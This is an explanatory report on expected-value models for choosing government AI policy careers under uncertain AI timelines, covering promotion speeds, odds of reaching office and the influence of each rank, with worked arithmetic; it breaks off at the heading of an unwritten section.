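# Expected-Value Models of Government AI Policy Careers Under Uncertain AI Timelines

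## What a career estimate of this kind measures

An expected-value model of a government AI policy career estimates how much influence over AI a person can expect to gain by working in government, given uncertainty about how soon AI will transform the world. A newcomer may need ten or twenty years to reach a senior post, and the important decisions may come before then.

Suppose a 24-year-old has two job offers in January 2027, one for an entry-level post in a US federal department and the other at a think tank that writes AI policy proposals. Junior staff at the think tank have some influence from their first year, but perhaps not much more by their tenth. Staff at the department have almost none at first, though the few who rise far enough have a great deal by the 2040s. The think tank is the better choice if AI transforms the world in 2029, but government is probably better if that happens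 in 2045. The 24-year-old has to choose before knowing which will happen, and an explicit estimate weights each possibility by its probability.

### The terms

The expected value of a choice is the average of its possible results, each weighted by its probability. Toby Ord's *Broad Timelines*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, gives the example of a book that needs about five years to be planned, written and published and to have any real effect. Ord puts the chance that transformative AI arrives within those five years at about 1 in 5. Even if the book would be worthless in that case, its expected value is still 80% of what Ord would otherwise have assigned to it, a smaller loss than one might expect on hearing that the book may come out too late.

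An expected value is an average over possible outcomes, so it can differ from what happens to a typical person. *Working in US AI policy* (2019), by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, recommends the path even though it expects the median entrant to have little social impact. The average is high because a few people may have a large impact by being in the right post at the right moment.

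Transformative AI here means AI that changes the world on the scale of civilisation. Ord's examples include AI that doubles the global rate of technological progress and AI that makes half of all people permanently unemployable. Ord uses this threshold because plans that come to fruition after that point are likely to face heavy disruption. Other forecasters use different thresholds, so two people who name different years may be forecasting different events.

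A timeline distribution is the set of probabilities that a forecaster gives to transformative AI arriving in each year or period. An invented distribution might start with 10% for 2027 and 18% for 2028, and end with a late tail that covers all the probability after 2036. The yearly hazard is the chance that transformative AI arrives in a given year if it has not arrived before. In the invented distribution, 90% of the probability remains at the start of 2028, so the hazard for 2028 is 18 ÷ 90, or 20%. A year's hazard can be much higher than its probability. For example, the probability for 2040 may be tiny only because most of the probability falls earlier, while the hazard for 2040 is still high.

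80,000 Hours' *Career capital* defines career capital as the skills, connections, credentials and money that help a person have a bigger impact later. In government, reputation probably matters more than money. A master's degree in public policy is the standard example, since it can let someone enter the bureaucracy at a higher level.

The last component is the replacement effect, the part of a post's influence that someone else would have exercised anyway. In 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)*, co-founder Benjamin Todd gives the example of a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. If another surgeon would have taken the job, the first one has added fewer than 100 saved lives. How many fewer is hard to know, because the hospital might have found nobody at that salary, or somebody worse, and the surgeon who missed out is free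 to do good elsewhere. Todd wrote the piece partly to apologise for earlier articles that had implied the surgeon's added impact was close to zero. The 24-year-old's likely rival is another capable graduate, so the estimate should count only the difference between what the two would do in the same post, which is negative if the rival would do better.

### The government ladder

A new congressional staffer often starts on the personal staff of one member, covering whatever the office needs, and later tries to move to a committee, whose staff are more closely involved in writing legislation. Nearly all these jobs are partisan, and staffers generally have more influence when their party has the majority.

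Career civil servants stay on when the presidency changes hands, and they mainly carry out policy. Their top tier is the Senior Executive Service, which has roughly 7,000 posts just below the political level, filled mostly by people who rose within government. Above them are about 4,000 political appointees, who are chosen by the president, the vice president or agency heads and leave with the administration. Many appointees come from industry, universities or think tanks. Someone who has spent a decade outside the US government can therefore enter it near the top, provided that their party holds the White House.

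80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* advises against a low-level civil service job as a first step, because reaching a senior role usually takes so long. A junior job with a lawmaker, or a relevant degree first, fits the organisation's advice better. Senior career posts are also less secure than they were. Hsu (2026), in *Trump strips job protections from 8,000 federal workers*, reported that President Trump had signed an order removing job protections from about 8,000 senior career officials, whom the government can now fire for any reason. An estimate that assumes senior career officials keep their posts when the president changes now needs to allow for dismissal.

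In the United Kingdom, ministers sit in Parliament, career officials run the departments under them, and the political appointees are a small group of special advisers. An election can replace the ministers and advisers, but the officials remain. Departments also draft most of the bills that become law, so parliamentary staff have less influence on legislation than their American counterparts. A British career estimate therefore depends more on the pace of ordinary promotion, and less on which party wins, than an American one does.

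Four ranks are enough to model these posts. The junior rank covers entry-level analysts and legislative aides, and the middle rank covers experienced officials and most committee staff. The senior rank covers the Senior Executive Service and most appointees. The top rank covers the heads of departments and agencies and the closest advisers to the president or prime minister.

### The basic formula

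Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* splits the value of a strategy into two parts: the probability of each timeline scenario, and the expected impact of the strategy if that scenario comes true. On a career ladder the second part depends on rank, which gives:

value = Σ over periods t of P(t) × [ Σ over ranks r of H(r, t) × I(r) ]

P(t) is the chance that transformative AI arrives in period t. H(r, t) is the chance that the person then holds rank r, and I(r) is the influence of that rank, minus the replacement effect. The sum in square brackets is the person's expected influence in that period, and the outer sum averages it over the timeline distribution.

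This example covers one period (own arithmetic, with invented inputs). Suppose each rank has three times the influence of the rank below, an influence ratio of 3, so that junior, middle, senior and top count as 1, 3, 9 and 27. Suppose also that transformative AI has a 20% chance of arriving in 2035–2038. By then, the 24-year-old has a 20% chance of still being junior, a 40% chance of being in the middle rank, a 10% chance of being senior and no chance of being at the top. The remaining 30% is the chance of having left government, which counts here as zero influence.

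- Expected influence: 0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 + 0.1 × 9 = 2.3
- Contribution of the period: 0.2 × 2.3 = 0.46

Doing this calculation for every period and adding the results gives the value of the career. The one-in-ten chance of a senior post contributes 0.9 of the 2.3, almost two-fifths, so a small error in that chance changes the estimate more than the same error in the chance of a more junior post.

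The formula measures influence and assumes that the person uses it well. But 80,000 Hours rates the risk of accidental harm as higher in US government work than in most other AI governance careers. It lists ways this can happen, such as tying AI safety to one political camp or giving the impression that someone is managing the risks when nobody is.

### Snapshot and cumulative models

As written, the formula is a snapshot model, which counts only the influence a person holds when transformative AI arrives. Todd reasons roughly this way in a May 2026 interview for 80,000 Hours. Someone who has spent ten years working up to an influential government position might be able to help 10 or even 100 times more than a fresh graduate. That could justify betting on a later arrival, despite the chance of being too late.

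A cumulative model adds up all the work done before transformative AI arrives. The blog Multiplier uses this kind of model in a simplified case close to the one above. Someone choosing in January 2027 can take an entry-level policy job at once or spend two years on a master's degree that makes each later year 40% more impactful. If transformative AI arrives at the end of 2033, the job gives seven years of work at a value of 1 per year, for a total of 7. The degree gives five years at 1.4, which is also 7, so the two options tie. A snapshot model would favor the degree because it counts only the person's influence at the end of 2033, which is 1.4 with the degree and 1 without it.

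Turning the formula into a cumulative one takes a single change. Work done in 2028 counts in every scenario where transformative AI has not arrived before 2028, so the weight on each period becomes S(t), the chance that it has not arrived before the period begins:

value = Σ over periods t of S(t) × [ Σ over ranks r of H(r, t) × I(r) ]

Even with only two periods, the snapshot and cumulative models can rank the two careers differently. The inputs in this example are invented, and the arithmetic is this report's own. Suppose transformative AI has a 40% chance of arriving at the end of the first period and a 60% chance of arriving at the end of the second. The snapshot model then weights the periods 0.4 and 0.6. The cumulative model weights them 1 and 0.6, because work in the first period always counts, while work in the second counts only if transformative AI has not already arrived. The government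 career has an expected influence of 1 in the first period and 5 in the second. The think-tank career has 3 in both.

| Career | Snapshot value | Cumulative value |
|---|---|---|
| Government (1, then 5) | 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 5 = 3.4 | 1 × 1 + 0.6 × 5 = 4.0 |
| Think tank (3, then 3) | 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 3 = 3.0 | 1 × 3 + 0.6 × 3 = 4.8 |

Government wins under the snapshot model and loses under the cumulative one, with the same person, the same jobs and the same forecast.

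The two models can rank careers differently because the hazard changes over time. The chance that transformative AI arrives in a period equals the chance that it has not arrived before then, multiplied by the hazard for that period, or P(t) = S(t) × hazard. If the hazard were constant, every snapshot weight would be the same fraction of the matching cumulative weight, and the two models would rank all careers alike. In the example, the hazard rises from 40% in the first period to 100% in the second. If it stayed at 40% and we ignored later periods, the snapshot values would be 1.6 for government and 1.92 for the think tank. These are exactly 40% of the cumulative values, so the think tank would rank higher in both models. Compared with the cumulative model, the snapshot model gives more weight to slow careers if a forecaster expects the hazard to rise through the 2030s, and less if they expect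 it to be unusually high in the next few years and then fall.

Which model fits better depends on when the crucial decisions are made. The snapshot model fits if a handful of officials make them in the few months around the arrival of transformative AI, while the cumulative model fits if laws, agencies and technical standards build up over years and the final months mostly show the results of earlier work. Multiplier's view is between the two. It expects the most important decisions to fall in the years before and after the key milestones, and thinks some have probably been made already. As set out here, neither model counts anything a person does after transformative AI arrives.

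### Compared with what

A model of this kind can compare careers, but a value of 3.4 means nothing on its own because the unit is arbitrary (one junior official's influence, say). Doubling every influence figure would double the value of both careers and leave the choice unchanged. Similarly, the replacement effect changes the choice only when one job is easier to fill with someone just as good. If rival candidates would have supplied half of the influence in either job, the discount cancels out.

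It is often useful to calculate the alternative's break-even value, which is how good it would have to be to match government. In the two-period example, suppose the think tank offers the same influence, a, in both periods. Under the snapshot model, the think tank is worth 0.4a + 0.6a = a, so it beats government when a is above 3.4. Under the cumulative model, it is worth 1.6a, so it beats government when a is above 4.0 ÷ 1.6 = 2.5. The 24-year-old needs to settle which model is right only if a is between 2.5 and 3.4, because government is better under both models below that range and the think tank is better under both above it.

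Real alternatives are seldom so separate. In its 2019 guide, revised in 2023, 80,000 Hours generally preferred a policy job at a leading AI company to a similarly senior one in Washington, partly because moving from the company into government later looked fairly easy. It also regards junior think-tank jobs as good preparation for work in Congress or the executive branch. The 24-year-old is therefore comparing two routes, and the one that starts outside government may still lead into it.

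The better a person's best option is relative to the next best, the more risk of arriving too late they can accept. Ord lists climbing the ladder in government among the kinds of work that have an impact only after some years. He guesses that if someone's best option before considering timelines takes five to ten years to have an impact, it remains the best about half the time after considering them, because a person's first choice is quite often several times better than the second. A 24-year-old with an unusual gift for bureaucratic politics and no great talent for research can therefore accept a fair chance of arriving too late, while one who would do nearly as well at the think tank has much less reason to.

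## The chance of reaching a given rank by a given year

The formula needs H(r, t), the chance that a person holds a given rank in a given period. Most published figures give something else, the chance that a person ever reaches a post at any point in a working life. A senior post that the 24-year-old reaches in 2050 adds nothing to the terms for the 2030s, so a lifetime chance has to be scaled down before it can go into the model:

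H(r, t) = A(r) × F(r, t) × K(r, t)

A(r) is the chance of ever reaching rank r. F(r, t) is the share of the people who ever reach it who do so by period t. K(r, t) is the chance that someone who has reached it is still there.

The scaling can be large, especially for political appointees. The National Academy of Public Administration's *Agencies in Transition* (2009) gives an average tenure of 3.3 years for Senate-confirmed appointees. In an invented example, someone has a 20% chance of becoming one at some point in a 20-year period, with every starting date equally likely. Their chance of being in post on any given day in that period is about 0.2 × 3.3 ÷ 20, or 3.3%. Using 20% in the formula instead would overstate their influence about sixfold.

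### Published odds of winning office

80,000 Hours has estimated the lifetime odds of becoming an elected politician. Elected office is not on the ordinary promotion ladder, but the method, reference-class forecasting, also applies to other posts. The forecaster finds a group the person belongs to and counts how many of its members succeed. 80,000 Hours' *What are your chances of getting elected to Congress, if you try?* (2015) starts with people who have worked as congressional staffers.

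1. About 15,000 politically oriented staffers work in Congress at any time. If each stays for five years, there are about 100,000 current and former staffers aged between 40 and 75, the ages at which most members serve.
2. Of the 535 members of Congress, 102 were former staffers. That is about 1 in 1,000 of the group.
3. Members leave after 12 years on average, so the seats change hands about three times while a person is between 40 and 75. The chance of ever holding one is therefore about 1 in 330.
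4. Perhaps 1 in 8 staffers hopes to become a member, and none of the others ever does. For those who hope to, the chance is about 1 in 40.

The 1 in 8 is a guess, and 80,000 Hours knew of no good data to replace it. The result depends heavily on this guess, as a second calculation in the same article shows. Harvard Law School had 18 alumni in Congress and about 20,000 graduates aged between 40 and 75, which gives a lifetime chance of 1 in 375, close to the staffers' 1 in 330. But contacts at the school thought that only 1 in 30 to 1 in 50 graduates would seriously consider running, which raises the odds for those who would to between 1 in 8 and 1 in 12. Staffers look several times less likely to succeed than Harvard lawyers almost entirely because 80,000 Hours assumed that a larger share of them were trying.

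The estimate also doesn't show how much the job itself helps. Staffers gain experience and contacts in Washington, but they were already keen on politics and good enough to win a competitive job. 80,000 Hours could not separate the two effects. Someone who resembles the typical staffer can use the odds as they stand to forecast their own rank, but not to work out how much taking the job would improve their chances.

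None of the four steps contains a date. The third spreads a person's chance over 35 years starting at age 40, which the 24-year-old reaches in about 2042. Leaving that step out gives a figure closer to the one required for the model. About 1 in 1,000 former staffers holds a seat at any one time, or 1 in 125 of those who hope to (own arithmetic). That is still an average over people aged 40 to 75, so it is much too high for a 33-year-old. If one in twenty of those who ever win a seat does so by 33 (an invented figure), a hopeful staffer with a 1 in 40 chance of ever winning one has a 1/40 × 1/20, or 1 in 800, chance of doing so by the end of 2035.

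80,000 Hours' *How hard is it to become Prime Minister of the United Kingdom?*, from 2012, applies the method to ever narrower groups.

| Group | Chance of ever becoming an MP |
|---|---|
| Everyone in the UK | 1 in 20,000 |
| Oxford graduates | 1 in 500 |
| Oxford graduates in philosophy, politics and economics | 1 in 125 |
| Presidents of Oxford's student union or debating society who pursue politics | up to 1 in 3 |

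The first three rows come from comparing the number of MPs from each group with the group's size. For instance, philosophy, politics and economics accounted for under 8% of Oxford's undergraduate degrees but more than a third of Oxford-educated MPs, so its graduates were about four times as likely as the average Oxford graduate to become an MP.

The last row is based on 22 people, 11 past presidents of each body, mostly from the 1970s and 1980s. Ten pursued politics in some form, and four of those became MPs. 80,000 Hours could not trace four others and assumed that half of them had tried and failed, which makes four successes in about 12 attempts. Because the sample is so small, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 10% to 65% (own arithmetic), and it does not account for how much British politics has changed since.

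A prime minister stays in office between a third and a half as long as an MP, so two or three people hold the office during a typical MP's time in the Commons. With 650 MPs, the average MP's chance of becoming prime minister is between 1 in 325 and 1 in 217 (own arithmetic). 80,000 Hours put the chance at up to 1 in 100 for an MP who had been one of these Oxford presidents, because most recent prime ministers had studied at Oxford. A president who is still a student has a 1 in 3 chance of becoming an MP, and so a chance of up to 1 in 300 of becoming prime minister.

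This estimate has no dates either, but the biographies behind it contain a few. Two of the four MPs won their seats about two years after going to work for a sitting MP, one of them by taking over the seat when the MP died. The other two took about 15 years. Four people are far too few to estimate F, but the wide gap suggests that luck strongly affects how quickly someone becomes an MP.

### How fast congressional staff move

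Data on speed are better for congressional staff. The Congressional Research Service used House pay records from each March from 2006 to 2016 to calculate how long staff in members' offices had been in their current jobs. A companion report covers House committees. Stays are short. Among legislative correspondents, who are near the bottom of a member's office, about 60% had been in the job for less than a year and under 2% for five years or more.

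These figures count only the time served so far. If everyone stayed in a job for the same length of time, people counted on a single day would be halfway through their stay on average, so full stays would be twice as long as the figures. If the chance of leaving didn't depend on time served, the typical full stay would match the figures. The table adds up the medians for one plausible route and gives the total under each assumption (own arithmetic).

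| Job | Median years in the job so far | Running total | Running total, doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff assistant, member's office | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Legislative correspondent | 0.8 | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| Legislative assistant | 1.2 | 2.9 | 5.8 |
| Professional staff member, committee | 2.0 | 4.9 | 9.8 |
| Senior professional staff member | 1.7 | 6.6 | 13.2 |
| Deputy staff director | 1.4 | 8.0 | 16.0 |

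On this route, a person reaches the middle rank by joining a committee's staff, which takes about three to six years. Becoming a committee's staff director, a senior job grouped here with the Senior Executive Service, takes about eight to 16 years.

The totals hold only if every move is a promotion and the next job is always open. Many staffers leave Congress, and a member's defeat or retirement can end several jobs at once. The Congressional Research Service did not follow individuals from one job to the next, so its figures can't show what share of staff assistants ever reach a committee. They provide evidence about F for people who keep rising, but hardly any about A.

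### How fast civil servants move

In the civil service, the best evidence is the age and experience of the people already at the top. In 1996, members of the Senior Executive Service were 51.9 years old on average and had 22.8 years of service, according to the Office of Personnel Management's *The Fact Book* (1997). By June 2010 the average age had risen to 53, according to the Office's *SES Member Profile*. The Partnership for Public Service's *Senior Executive Service* found that in 2022 most career members were in their fifties and more than a quarter were over 60.

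In 1996, the average member of the Senior Executive Service was 51.9 years old and had worked in government for 22.8 years, which implies a start at about 29. Some of those 22.8 years were spent in the Service. If that part was five years on average (an invented figure), members had joined the Service after about 18 years in government. A person who starts in January 2027 and rises at that pace would join in late 2044. Some people rise much faster, but these figures don't show how much the pace varies.

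The reference-class method gives a rough lifetime chance of reaching the same rank (own arithmetic). The Congressional Research Service's *The Senior Executive Service* (2026) counts 6,647 members in April 2026. The executive branch has about three million people, according to 80,000 Hours' guide *The US AI policy landscape*, so about 1 in 450 is a member at any time. If members stay for 10 years of a 30-year career, three people hold each post over that period, and the chance of ever holding one is about 1 in 150. If only one employee in ten is a serious candidate, a serious candidate's chance is about 1 in 15. The 10 years, the 30 years and the one in ten are all invented, and the one in ten affects the result as much as the 1 in 8 did for Congress.

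Until recently a federal rule also limited how fast employees could be promoted. The General Schedule, the main federal pay scale, has 15 grades, and most employees had to spend 52 weeks in one grade before moving up to the next. The requirement dates from the early 1950s, during the Korean War, when Congress wanted to stop the civil service from filling up with high-grade posts as it had in the Second World War. In May 2026 the Office of Personnel Management's *Elimination of Time in Grade* (2026) proposed abolishing the requirement, partly to fit a January 2025 order on hiring by merit. Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026) reported the final rule on 19 October.

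The change probably makes little difference to the chance of reaching a senior post. A graduate who starts at grade 7 typically needs six promotions to reach grade 15, moving through grades 9, 11, 12, 13 and 14. The old rule therefore allowed someone to reach the top of the scale in six years, while the average member of the Senior Executive Service had taken about three times as long to join the Service. Candidates for promotion must still meet the qualification standards, which usually means having a year of experience at the level of the grade below, though they may now have gained that experience elsewhere.

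The Office of Personnel Management does not expect many very fast promotions. It cites the China Lake project, a federal trial of broader pay bands, where staff at first rose more slowly than people on the General Schedule. *OPM is ending a promotion rule* (Tarquinii, 2026), a commentary by a former federal head of human resources, argues that managers now need to watch more closely who gets the assignments that make people competitive for promotion. A newcomer with a helpful manager may reach the middle rank a year or two sooner.

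### The advice against starting at the bottom

In 2026, 80,000 Hours advised against starting in a low-level civil service job because it takes so long to reach a senior role, and these figures support that advice. The advice does not apply to fairly senior civil servants or to people with a lot of career capital from outside government. It also applies less strongly to anyone who expects transformative AI in the late 2040s, because someone who started in 2027 and advanced at the average pace could have joined the Senior Executive Service by then.

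A master's degree does little to speed up early promotion. It usually lets a person start at grade 9 instead of grade 7, which saves one promotion, or about a year at the fastest pace the old rule allowed, but the degree takes about two years. It is more likely to help later, since many senior roles require or strongly favor an advanced degree. Someone who cares mainly about the early 2030s should probably not get a master's just to start at grade 9.

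### Faster routes, and the party they depend on

*The US AI policy landscape* suggests congressional staff jobs to people who expect the most important decisions on AI within three to five years, because these jobs may allow quicker advancement. They often require only a bachelor's degree. Fellowships place people in government with funding, training and mentoring. 80,000 Hours counts them among the best entry points, though many require an advanced degree. Fellows start a rank or two above entry level, but there are no figures on how quickly they rise afterwards.

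Political appointment lets people from outside government skip most of the lower ranks, but most White House staff arrive after years in Congress, federal agencies or think tanks. Many White House jobs also require a security clearance, which can take more than a year. A reasonable guess is that a 24-year-old would need eight to 15 years to reach a senior appointment by this route.

The balance between the routes has shifted since January 2025. Government Executive's *As the number of political appointees surge and career SES ranks shrink* (2026) reported that the Senior Executive Service had lost nearly 30% of its career members, while the number of political appointees was the highest in decades. According to the Congressional Research Service, the government has also told agencies to open some senior posts, including chief information officer, to political appointees. If the lost career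 posts are never restored, a civil servant's chance of reaching the senior rank is nearly 30% lower than it was. If a later president refills them, the unusual number of vacancies could allow people then in the middle rank to rise faster than the historical averages suggest.

Appointment also depends on which party holds the White House, and 80,000 Hours warns that even a past donation can tie a person to one party. Suppose that the 24-year-old is ready for a senior appointment by January 2033, when a presidential term begins, and that each party has an even chance of winning each election (own arithmetic, with invented inputs). The chance that the person's party has held office for at least one term since then is 50% by January 2037 and 75% by January 2041, and in the remaining cases even a very good candidate would not have been appointed.

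British politicians face the same problem. One of the four MPs in the Oxford sample entered the Commons as a Conservative in 1997, just as the party went into opposition. He became immigration minister when it returned to government in 2010, some 28 years after he began his career.

Weaker job protections for career officials also lower K, particularly for people who work on AI policy. COSSA's *OPM Final Rule Expands Excepted Service, Raises Workforce Concerns* explains that since March 2026 the government has been able to remove the right to appeal dismissal from career staff who make or advocate policy. If an official had a 20% chance of dismissal at each change of president (an invented figure), and the presidency changed hands in both 2029 and 2033, the official's chance of keeping the job through both would be 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%.

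### Rough ranges for the model

The table gives the resulting ranges for people who do reach each rank. In the table, the middle rank for civil servants starts at grade 13, four promotions above grade 7. The minimum under the old rule was therefore four years, and eight is a guess at a more ordinary pace.

| Route | Years to middle rank | Years to senior rank | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress | 3–6 | 8–16 | Time in post, added up |
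| Civil service | 4–8 | 15–21 | Old promotion rule; age and service of senior officials |
| Outside work, then appointment | Skipped | 8–15 | Guess |

Someone who starts in January 2027 reaches the middle rank between 2030 and 2035 on either of the first two routes. They reach a senior post between 2035 and 2043 through Congress or an appointment, and between 2042 and 2048 through the civil service. The earlier worked example used a 10% chance of a senior post in 2035–2038. That looks much too high for a career civil servant, though a strong candidate on one of the faster routes might have it.

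There are no official figures on how long it takes to reach the top rank, so 15 to 30 years is a guess. Presidents and prime ministers choose who fills these posts, often from people they already know. For most newcomers, the chance of holding such a post before 2040 is close to zero. Someone who happens to work early on for a future president is an exception, but hardly anyone can plan for that.

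Suppose that a congressional staffer has a 10% chance of ever reaching the senior rank, that the date is equally likely to fall anywhere between eight and 16 years after starting, and that nobody who reaches the rank leaves it. The chance of holding a senior post then rises steeply, from zero at year eight to 10% at year 16 (own arithmetic, with invented inputs).

- By the end of 2035, after nine years: 10% × 1/8 = 1.25%
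- By the end of 2038, after 12 years: 10% × 4/8 = 5%
- By the end of 2042, after 16 years: 10% × 8/8 = 10%

The chance of reaching the rank by 2038 is four times the chance of reaching it by 2035. Under the same assumptions, a civil servant's chance stays at zero until 2042.

The weakest input is A, the share of entrants who ever reach each rank. Estimating it properly would require records that follow people from their first government job, including those who leave. Data on the age at which officials join the Senior Executive Service would also help, because the ages of current members give only a wide range for it. For British officials, even how quickly they reach each rank is uncertain. The Oxford sample covers politicians, not officials, and the American ranges are a poor substitute because Britain has far fewer political appointments through which an outsider could enter near the top.

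## How much influence each rank carries

The formula also requires I(r), the influence of each rank, which nobody can observe directly. Some writers start with something a government controls, usually its budget, and estimate what share of it one person could redirect. Others assume that each promotion multiplies a person's influence by a fixed number.

### One politician's share of the budget

For 80,000 Hours, Christiano (2014), in *An estimate of the expected influence of becoming a politician*, calculated how much public spending an Oxford graduate in philosophy, politics and economics (PPE) could expect to redirect by going into British politics. The calculation starts with the whole UK budget and takes smaller and smaller shares of it:

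£720 billion × 1/16 × 1/300 = £150 million

The 1/16 is the share of spending that MPs and ministers influence. The 1/300 is one graduate's share of the influence of all MPs and ministers. Each is a product of other estimates. Christiano then applied two discounts to the £150 million.

| Factor | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| PPE graduates' share of the influence of MPs and ministers | 1/6 | Counts of graduates in office, weighted by judgement |
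| One motivated graduate's share within a year's PPE class | 1/50 | Class size, and conversations with students |
| MPs' and ministers' share of influence on policy | 1/8 | Judgement |
| Share of spending that policy determines | 1/2 | Judgement |
| Public spending in 2013 | £720 billion | Data |
| Discount for unusual aims | 1/4 to 1 | Judgement |
| Discount for specific aims | 1/5 to 1/2 | Judgement |

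The 1/6 estimate has the best evidence. About 5% of MPs had taken the degree, compared with 20–25% of the cabinet and shadow cabinet. The right figure depends on how influence is divided between ordinary MPs and ministers, and an equal split gives about 15%. The 1/50 estimate is rougher. About 200 British students take the degree each year, and perhaps a fifth to a third of them, or 40 to 67, are committed to a political career and so are serious contenders.

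The 1/8 comes from halving three times. Christiano gave half of all influence on policy to voters, half of the rest to officials, regulators and international bodies, and half of what then remained to party figures and interests other than MPs and ministers. Christiano based these shares on reading a few political memoirs, the news and a textbook on party politics. The 1/2 for spending is a fourth halving. If all four factors were a third instead of a half, the £150 million would fall to about £30 million, and if they were two-thirds, it would rise to about £470 million (own arithmetic).

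The discounts reflect how hard it is to use political influence for a particular purpose. An MP with an unusual cause has to bargain for support that a popular cause would get anyway, and later governments may drop the policy. Much of a politician's influence also works through precedent and public debate, which helps a broad aim such as evidence-based policy more than a narrow one such as funding a certain organisation. Together, the two discounts reduce £150 million to between £7.5 million and £75 million. For someone who wants one specific AI rule, the figure is probably near the lower end.

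Christiano put the error at a factor of ten or more. A tenfold error in either direction would widen the range to £750,000 to £750 million (own arithmetic). Christiano tried to choose cautious values throughout but still expected further research to lower the estimate.

The result also falls steeply for less select groups. For Oxford and Cambridge students as a whole, Christiano assumed a third of the influence of MPs and ministers, divided among about 8,000 undergraduates a year. Each student's share is 1/24,000, worth between £93,750 and £937,500 after discounting. Most of these students never try to enter politics, so Christiano guessed that those who do should count for at least ten times as much, or roughly £1–10 million, which is still about an eighth of the PPE figure.

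These sums cover a whole career, even though the budget is for one year. Christiano divided one year's spending among one year's graduates, because the ratio stays the same over N years, when both are N times as large. This avoids guessing how long anyone stays in office. But the result combines the chance of reaching office with the influence of office and contains no dates, so it can't be used directly as I(r) in the formula.

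Dividing a total by the number of people who share it also gives an average, but someone choosing a career needs to know what one more entrant would add. A reader of *Expected impact of a career in AI safety* raised this objection to the essay, which divides a research field's total impact by its headcount. Five hundred researchers would probably achieve much more than half of what 1,000 would. The gap between the average and what one more person adds may be wider in politics, because the number of seats is fixed and every winner displaces someone.

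### The American figure

In 2015, 80,000 Hours made a simpler estimate for the US Congress. Dividing a federal budget of $4 trillion among 535 members gives about $7.5 billion each. If members' opinions can redirect only 10% of that, each member can move about $750 million a year.

With Christiano's figures, the same calculation gives each of the 650 MPs influence over about £69 million a year (£720 billion × 1/16 ÷ 650). At $1.50 to the pound, that is about $104 million, a seventh of the American figure (own arithmetic). Most of the difference comes from the size of the budgets, since the estimated shares that politicians can redirect, 10% and 6%, are fairly close.

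An annual figure for one post is easier to use in the model. 80,000 Hours valued a 1 in 100 chance of a seat at $7.5 million, counting only one year in office. Over the average 12 years, the same chance would be worth $90 million. At the one-year value, the hopeful staffer's 1 in 800 chance of winning a seat by the end of 2035 would be worth about $0.9 million in 2035, if nobody who wins a seat leaves before then (own arithmetic).

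### Why budgets are a poor guide to AI policy

Budget share is a poor measure of an official's influence on AI, because much of a government's influence on AI requires little public spending. By that measure, the most influential officials would be those who run pensions and health care. New York's RAISE Act, in the version the state legislature first passed, requires companies that spend more than $100 million on training a model to follow a safety plan and report safety incidents to the state. A legislative aide who persuaded colleagues to raise the threshold to $1 billion would have freed many developers from the law without changing public spending. An export control on AI chips may take a handful of officials a few months to write and still redirect billions of dollars of private trade. An adviser can also influence AI without public spending by persuading a president to delay the release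 of a dangerous model during a crisis.

Christiano suggested that the same method could be used for regulation, with the total being how far regulation can shift private activity, but expected one person's share to be much harder to estimate. The shares would probably need to change too. Giving voters half of the influence may be reasonable for taxes and hospitals, but few voters follow how a covered AI model is defined, so the people who write that definition may have a larger share.

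In 2015, 80,000 Hours guessed that regulation, foreign policy and the rest of Congress's work might make a seat twice as influential as the dollar figures implied. For someone who cares only about AI, doubling the dollar-based estimate may be far too little. Money is a reasonable measure of influence over public funding for AI safety research, but it misses most of what an AI regulator does.

### A fixed ratio for each promotion

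With a fixed influence ratio, the modeler doesn't have to decide what to count. Trevor Levin's model of career delays uses a ratio of 3, and the table compares this with ratios of 2 and 5.

| Influence ratio | Junior | Middle | Senior | Top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 25 | 125 |

The top rank is almost 16 times as influential with a ratio of 5 as with a ratio of 2. The ratio also affects how much a small chance of a senior post is worth. Suppose a serious candidate has a 1 in 15 chance of joining the Senior Executive Service. In units of one junior official's influence, that chance is worth 4/15, or 0.27, with a ratio of 2, 0.6 with a ratio of 3, and 1.67 with a ratio of 5 (own arithmetic). Of these three ratios, only 5 makes the chance worth more than a guaranteed junior post.

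Christiano's figures allow a rough check on the ratio. If the 650 MPs as a body and a cabinet of about 25 have equal influence, which is the split behind the 15%, each cabinet minister has about 26 times the influence of each MP. An MP normally passes through two lower ministerial ranks on the way to the cabinet, so there are three promotions, each with a ratio of about 3. If the cabinet has three-quarters of the influence, the ratio is about 4.3, and if it has a quarter, about 2.1 (own arithmetic). A range of 2 to 5 therefore looks reasonable for British politicians, though the split is a judgement.

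The same check fails for the US civil service as a whole. With a ratio of 3, the 6,647 members of the Senior Executive Service would have 9 units of influence each, or about 60,000 in total. The other three million or so employees would have at least three million units, so the senior officials would have at most about 2% of the total, which is implausibly low. Most federal employees deliver services rather than make policy, so a ratio makes sense only among people who work on the same policy. A better check would need a count of federal AI policy staff at each rank.

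### Staff who draft and officials who decide

The ratio should be low if staff settle most of a policy before it reaches the people who approve it, and high if ministers and appointees make nearly all the important decisions.

Members of Congress spend only about a quarter of their time on policy, and they delegate a great deal. The journalist Robert Kaiser, who wrote a history of the financial reforms after the 2008 crisis, noted that committee staff often influence the substance of a law more than members do. Officials also have discretion in how they carry out a policy. Even a narrow budget item leaves many decisions to the civil servants who spend the money, which is partly why Christiano assumed that policy determines only half of spending.

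The most junior staff have less room to influence policy. A junior legislative aide in the House may spend half to three-quarters of the time answering constituents. Committee chairs set the agenda and control much of the hiring, so their staff mostly draft what the chair wants. At most about one in ten introduced bills becomes law. Christiano thought people generally regard ministers as much more influential than anyone else in making policy, though the evidence for this was anecdotal.

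Most of the evidence for staff influence concerns committee staff, who are in the middle rank here, so it suggests a large step in influence from junior to middle and perhaps a smaller one from middle to senior. Staff who understand AI probably have more influence because few members understand it. But staff expertise matters much less in deciding whether to have a law at all, which is often up to party leaders or the president.

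An uneven scale such as 1, 5, 10 and 40 may therefore fit Congress better than 1, 3, 9 and 27 (invented figures). On that scale, someone who joins a committee's staff in 2031 already has half the influence of a senior official, so a career in Congress would lose less value if transformative AI arrived before the person reached the senior rank.

### An estimate for one seat in Congress

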